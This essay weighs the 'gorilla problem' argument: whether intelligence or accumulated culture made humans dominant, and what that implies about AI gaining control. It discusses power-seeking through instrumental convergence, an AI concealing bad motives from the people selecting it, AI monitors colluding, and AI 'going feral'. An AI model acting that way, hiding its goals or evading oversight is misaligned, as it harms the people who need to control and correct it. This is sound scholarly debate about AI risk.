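Both reasoning and accident improved the West Greenland kayak. When guns arrived, hunters found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, borrowing the idea of a ship's rudder from another culture. It worked badly, but younger men copied it. Embarrassed by their clumsy versions, they hid the plates below the waterline, and this accidentally produced the crucial improvement, because the plates kept the kayak steady there. Hunters improved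 the design over the next 50 years.

Recent modelling also suggests that intelligence and culture depend on each other. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated populations relied on social learning only when individuals had a moderate ability to gather information for themselves. Less able individuals had nothing reliable to teach, and very able ones had little need to learn from others. People are very able yet still learn most of what they know from others. This fits the model only if human ways of life are so demanding that even able individuals need help.

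Which hypothesis explains more depends on the comparison. Reasoning may explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, since no chimpanzee could learn to make an Inuit bow, even with patient teaching. It explains very little of the difference between Franklin's men and the Netsilik, or between people 100,000 years ago and people today, since their brains are about the same size. Human power over other species grew mostly during the last 100,000 years, so accumulated knowledge better explains this growth, even if only an unusually intelligent ape could have started accumulating it.

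## The argument from human dominance to powerful AI

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from human dominance. They reason that people control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people might come to control what happens to people. The strength of this argument depends on which kind of intelligence made humans dominant, and the cognitive and cultural niche hypotheses differ on this.

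The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument well known in a 2014 book. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their position to cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and people's fate could similarly come to depend on machines.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The Next Web's reviewer thought humans probably could not, given how little attention the control of AI was getting at the time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also trace human power to intelligence, and argue with more certainty that a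 superhuman AI developed with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have more control over the fate of gorillas and other apes than those apes have themselves.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans in the same sense.
4. AI systems could therefore come to control the fate of humans.

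People clearly control the fate of gorillas, since they largely decide whether gorillas survive by hunting, clearing forest and setting up reserves. This control need not be deliberate, as the hunters who wiped out the mammoths presumably never meant to.

But the conclusion also requires that greater intelligence is generally enough to gain control, and there are obvious counterexamples. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. It calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) adds that elephants do not rule gnats.

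A defender could reply that intelligence brings this sort of power only above some threshold. No chimpanzee can invent a mousetrap, but people can invent one and keep improving it. Such a threshold would explain the mice and the elephants. However, gorillas are below it and people are above it, so the human case doesn't show what happens when both sides can invent things and one is better at it.

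The words "in the same sense" matter just as much. If accumulated knowledge made humans dominant, but AI systems surpass people only at individual reasoning, the argument uses "intelligence" to mean two different things and the conclusion does not follow.

Carlsmith's main objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. Bostrom also thinks humans have an advantage because they make the first move. Carlsmith adds that some control over the process does not guarantee a good result.

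### If individual reasoning was decisive

The argument works most directly if humans became dominant because each person could reason better than an ape. An AI that reasoned better than any person would then have the same kind of advantage over people.

Machines would not face the physical limits of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith notes that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Optical signals also travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. A nerve cell firing and a chip cycle are not equal amounts of thinking, so these figures don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person. They do suggest that evolution stopped well short of what is physically possible.

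A machine can greatly outperform people only where there is a lot of room to improve on human performance. Nobody can do better at tic-tac-toe than a careful human player, and the weather is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Grace guesses that most of the areas that matter have a lot of room, but says this isn't obvious. In a war or an election, though, a side needs only to be better than its opponent, so a modest improvement could be enough to win.

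The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect less room for improvement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is so far ahead of people at chess because chess, unlike most real-world tasks, rewards rapid calculation. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

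The prediction about persuasion needs careful testing. In one study, some people gave a £20 bonus to charity after talking to an AI, but people often give to charity anyway. Even if the prediction is true, it may not be very reassuring, because an AI might gain influence by persuading people to do things that benefit them, such as giving it more of their work.

Grace doubts that intelligence usually outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, does not have great influence in the world. One objection is that people are too alike for such comparisons to show much, but Grace replies that human abilities can vary widely. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while an amateur may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who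 moves at random.

The chess figures are rough, and the income figures compare people who live under the same laws and buy the same technology. They are good evidence that a somewhat cleverer person does not take over a society, but much weaker evidence about a machine whose intelligence is far outside the human range.

The bigger problem is that individual reasoning explains little of the growth in human power over the last 100,000 years, as cases like Franklin's expedition suggest. The version of the argument based on individual reasoning therefore has the weaker historical support, even though it leads most directly to the conclusion.

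In an earlier essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) answers this by crediting the brain with social organisation and accumulated technology as well, because every invention and theory had to pass through a human mind. On this view, culture is a product of intelligence, so it is not a rival explanation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence also connects intelligence with social life in a blog post, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), but he believes that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model each other to plan together. He finds it hard to separate individual intelligence from collective intelligence.

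Bostrom's reply works well for the comparison with apes, since no ape could build up human technology however long it had. It works less well for the timing, because human brains reached about their modern size long before the wave of extinctions. A powerful mind may therefore have little effect on the world until it has enough knowledge. AI systems would not have to wait that long, because people have already written down much of that knowledge.

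### If learning from others was decisive

Perhaps humans surpassed other apes mainly because they learn so well from one another. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, already do something similar by learning from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. Grace's best guess is that AI systems are easily better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge.

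Some of that stock is unwritten. People pick up customs and skills by living and working with others, and a factory owner benefits from the designers' ideas even if nobody recorded them. An AI that had read every book about kayaks might still lack some of what a kayak builder's apprentice knows. But Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn these things too if people gave them the same opportunities.

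A human expert may need years to train a successor, who often turns out less skilled. An AI is much easier to duplicate or edit than a brain, and Carlsmith notes that information also passes more easily between AI systems. Duplication would remove the problem in Henrich's model of Tasmania, where small populations lose skills because most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy. An exact duplicate would have the same skills as the original, so even one AI system could keep a difficult skill indefinitely.

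Exact copying also has a weakness in the same model. Skills improve because a few learners happen to do better than the person they copied, and a thousand identical copies of an AI system would include no such learner. AI systems would have to improve in some other way, for example through further training or by running different experiments and sharing the results.

AI systems could also do research themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and they expected its role to grow gradually. They doubt that more research always means faster progress. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but they cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This may be because human researchers cannot read everything, in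 which case it might not apply to AI. But even for AI, Grace notes, faster thinking would speed up research only where thinking is the main bottleneck, and in medicine it is not.

### If stored knowledge was decisive

Grace thinks people who attribute human success to individual intelligence have got the history wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of ordinary intelligence. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day, but Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from things like banks and the internet, which let huge numbers of strangers work together.

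If this is right, an AI as clever as one person, or even twice as clever, would have almost none of humanity's power. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. It took that long even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so a machine somewhat cleverer than him could not be expected to build them alone.

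However, people could run many copies of an AI. If one copy could do the work of one engineer, 100,000 copies might match the project's workforce, provided there were enough computers to run them and they could work together. Grace accepts that a large set of AI systems could achieve a great deal. She says that the total amount of thinking AI systems do, and how much of it serves their own goals, matters more than whether any one of them is cleverer than a person. She also mentions an exception. If the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, the first AI to solve a harder one has surpassed all of them at once.

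Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history to argue that humans will remain more powerful than AI. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but are enormously more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before modern technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they argue that it should be compared with people who use it, and they do not think it will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

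This is a fair correction to the picture of a lone machine outwitting unaided humans. But it counts the AI as part of the human side, which makes sense only if the AI does what people want, and whether it will is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than accept its moves. If many important tasks became like chess, people could be formally in charge while machines made nearly all the decisions. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many tasks will be like chess.

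Some critics of the argument accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Computer security already follows the rule of giving each program only the access it needs, and engineers build circuit breakers that shut a system down when it passes a safety limit. People could also audit AI systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. Gorillas never had any such controls over humans. But these safeguards work only as long as companies and governments keep them in place, and loosening them will often save money.

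### Power inside a human society

Grace also points out that a person's power depends on what other people allow. Somebody who can own property, take a job, vote or become president can do far more than an equally clever person without those rights. AI systems may have none of these rights. Any money they earn will probably go to their owners, so their work could make the owners rich without making the systems more powerful. People may also avoid using AI for important jobs because they cannot tell whether to trust it.

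This is one of her better objections, because humans never needed gorillas to give them jobs or food, while AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. That dependence might not last, since owners have good commercial reasons to let AI systems manage money, write software and run equipment. An AI could then have a great deal of practical power without any legal rights.

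People could also use some AI systems to monitor others. That would fail if the systems colluded, which seems more likely if they are copies of one original. But human conspirators usually find it hard to organise in secret, and AI systems might too.

Grace's last objection is that the case for AI risk would apply equally well to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ somewhat from what is good for people, and it can do things that no individual can. Companies cause plenty of harm, but few people expect one to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that companies consist of people, whose abilities limit them and whose values partly guide them. Grace would accept this reply if it were made part of the argument. The worry would then be about systems that can outdo organised groups of humans and do not need human staff, which is much harder than being cleverer than a person.

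Most of these objections are reasons to expect AI to gain power slowly. They are less reassuring about the long run, because developers are unlikely to stop at systems that are slightly better than one person. Grace still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### Would AI want control?

An AI that could control humanity might have no reason to do so. The usual argument that it would have one is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals share some of the same reasons to act. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Carlsmith bases his case on this idea, not on the comparison with chimpanzees. He notes that leaked nuclear waste is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas an AI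 that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. In 2021 he estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and the following year he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

Grace answers that the difficulty of taking over matters as well as the benefits. Taking over the universe would help her a little with nearly every goal she has, including finding romance, but it would be far too difficult, so she never considers it. It would be a sensible plan for an AI only if the AI found it far easier. Many useful systems may also lack the kind of goals that would lead them to seek power. Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so.

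Other researchers expect AI to get its motives from natural selection, as animals did. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems vary, that some do better than others and that later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Those are the conditions for natural selection. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies to favour selfish and deceptive AI.

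The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that intelligence, especially collective intelligence, made humans dominant, but they do not accept this prediction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI development to dog breeding. Breeders prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing, which made many breeds gentle and obedient. Variation, inheritance and selection were all present, but people did the selecting. As long as people decide which AI systems to keep and copy, selfish ones should be at a disadvantage.

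The comparison has limits, which Boudry and Friederich largely acknowledge. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might want aggressive AI. Companies might choose whichever system makes the most money, even if it is dangerous. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not always make technology less safe, since airlines and nuclear power became much safer over the decades. But engineers understand a reactor's possible failures far better than anybody understands the inner workings of a modern AI system.

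A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because an AI would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. That is a good reply to the idea that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but training could still produce a bad motive by accident, which the AI then conceals.

Boudry and Friederich do think that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that systems copied themselves and competed without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who also distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves by itself in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human intelligence. Boudry thinks this is further away than they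 suggest. If AI did go feral, the gorilla problem would be the wrong comparison, and an invasive pest might be a better one.

*The Selfish Machine?* leaves instrumental convergence aside, so it answers only one of the two reasons to expect AI to seek power. In the Quillette article, Boudry says instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. It does, but his domestication argument does not show that those assumptions are wrong.

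The human case suggests that an AI may not need a desire for dominance to endanger people. People endangered gorillas by clearing forest for farmland and timber and by hunting them for meat, not because of an instinct to rule over them. An AI could harm people in a similar way if it pursued some other goal on a large scale and had too little concern for them. Whether it had that concern would depend on how people trained it, an influence that gorillas never had over humans.

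### Is intelligence bad for survival?

Klotz challenges the assumption that general intelligence is valuable. He measures success by how long a species or lineage lasts. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, and only about 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. By contrast, one family of bacteria, which includes one of the most radiation-resistant organisms known, has lasted hundreds of millions of years without endangering itself.

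Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. About three-quarters of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate varied diets and lived in burrows or water. Researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. But no animal of the time could have seen the asteroid coming or stored food for the years that followed, so the extinction does not show whether human-like intelligence would have helped. Klotz accepts that a more advanced intelligence might do better, but notes that this is speculation.

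His claim that only intelligence creates such threats is also too strong. A herd that overgrazes an island can starve itself, although this usually endangers only that population, not the species. The larger problem is that he has only one example of a species with human-like intelligence, and it has not gone extinct. He says himself that 300,000 years is too short to judge whether intelligence is a good long-term strategy, so it is also too short to conclude that intelligence tends to destroy those who have it.

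Even if Klotz is right, his argument does little to weaken the gorilla problem, which is about power rather than how long a species lasts. He accepts that intelligence brings "extraordinary instrumental power". If people destroyed themselves in a nuclear war next year, they would still have controlled the fate of gorillas until then, and the war might well kill the gorillas too. An AI could likewise take control from humanity and later destroy itself. Klotz's argument relies on the link between intelligence and power, because a species has to be very powerful to invent something that could wipe it out.

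The paradox is more relevant to whether alignment is enough to make AI safe. Most AI safety research aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AI would be dangerous, because it could change the world in ways that neither it nor anyone else could predict. He therefore thinks that people who want to build such systems should have to show that the risks are manageable.

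An obedient AI could help people invent something disastrous, but greater intelligence might also make disasters easier to foresee and prevent. People have already used their intelligence to eradicate smallpox. Klotz's argument depends on the power to cause harm growing faster than the ability to anticipate it. That may have been true of humans in the 20th century, but it isn't clearly true of intelligence in general.

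### What a single case can support

Human dominance proves that a physically unimpressive animal can gain control over the fate of nearly every other large animal, and the human mind and culture had a lot to do with it. A computer's lack of muscles is therefore a poor reason to dismiss powerful AI. Orcas show that a large brain may not achieve much without hands, but an AI could operate machines or pay people to act for it.

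It is much harder to learn from this one case why humans succeeded. If someone considers the cognitive and cultural niche hypotheses equally likely, and thinks humans would have become dominant under either, the fact that they did leaves the odds at one to one. Only more specific evidence, such as the lost kayaks of the Polar Inuit, can favour one hypothesis over the other. Humans also differ from other apes in several ways, including language, cooperation and shared childcare, and AI systems may match people in some of these but not others.

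One case also cannot provide a probability. People chose this example because they already knew that the more intelligent species had won, and they don't write about the pairs in which it didn't. Across all pairs of species, greater intelligence usually does not bring control, and counting only species with open-ended culture leaves a tiny sample. The human case doesn't provide a timetable either, since human power grew over tens of thousands of years and AI would start with different knowledge and run at a different speed.

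The Neanderthals may be a closer parallel to humans facing powerful AI than gorillas are. They had large brains and good weapons, so they were above any threshold that separates humans from other apes. Their disappearance suggests that a modest advantage in culture or numbers can be enough to replace a capable rival, though migration and chance might also explain it. Unlike the Neanderthals, who had no part in making their competitors, people can still decide what kinds of AI to build and how much to let them do.
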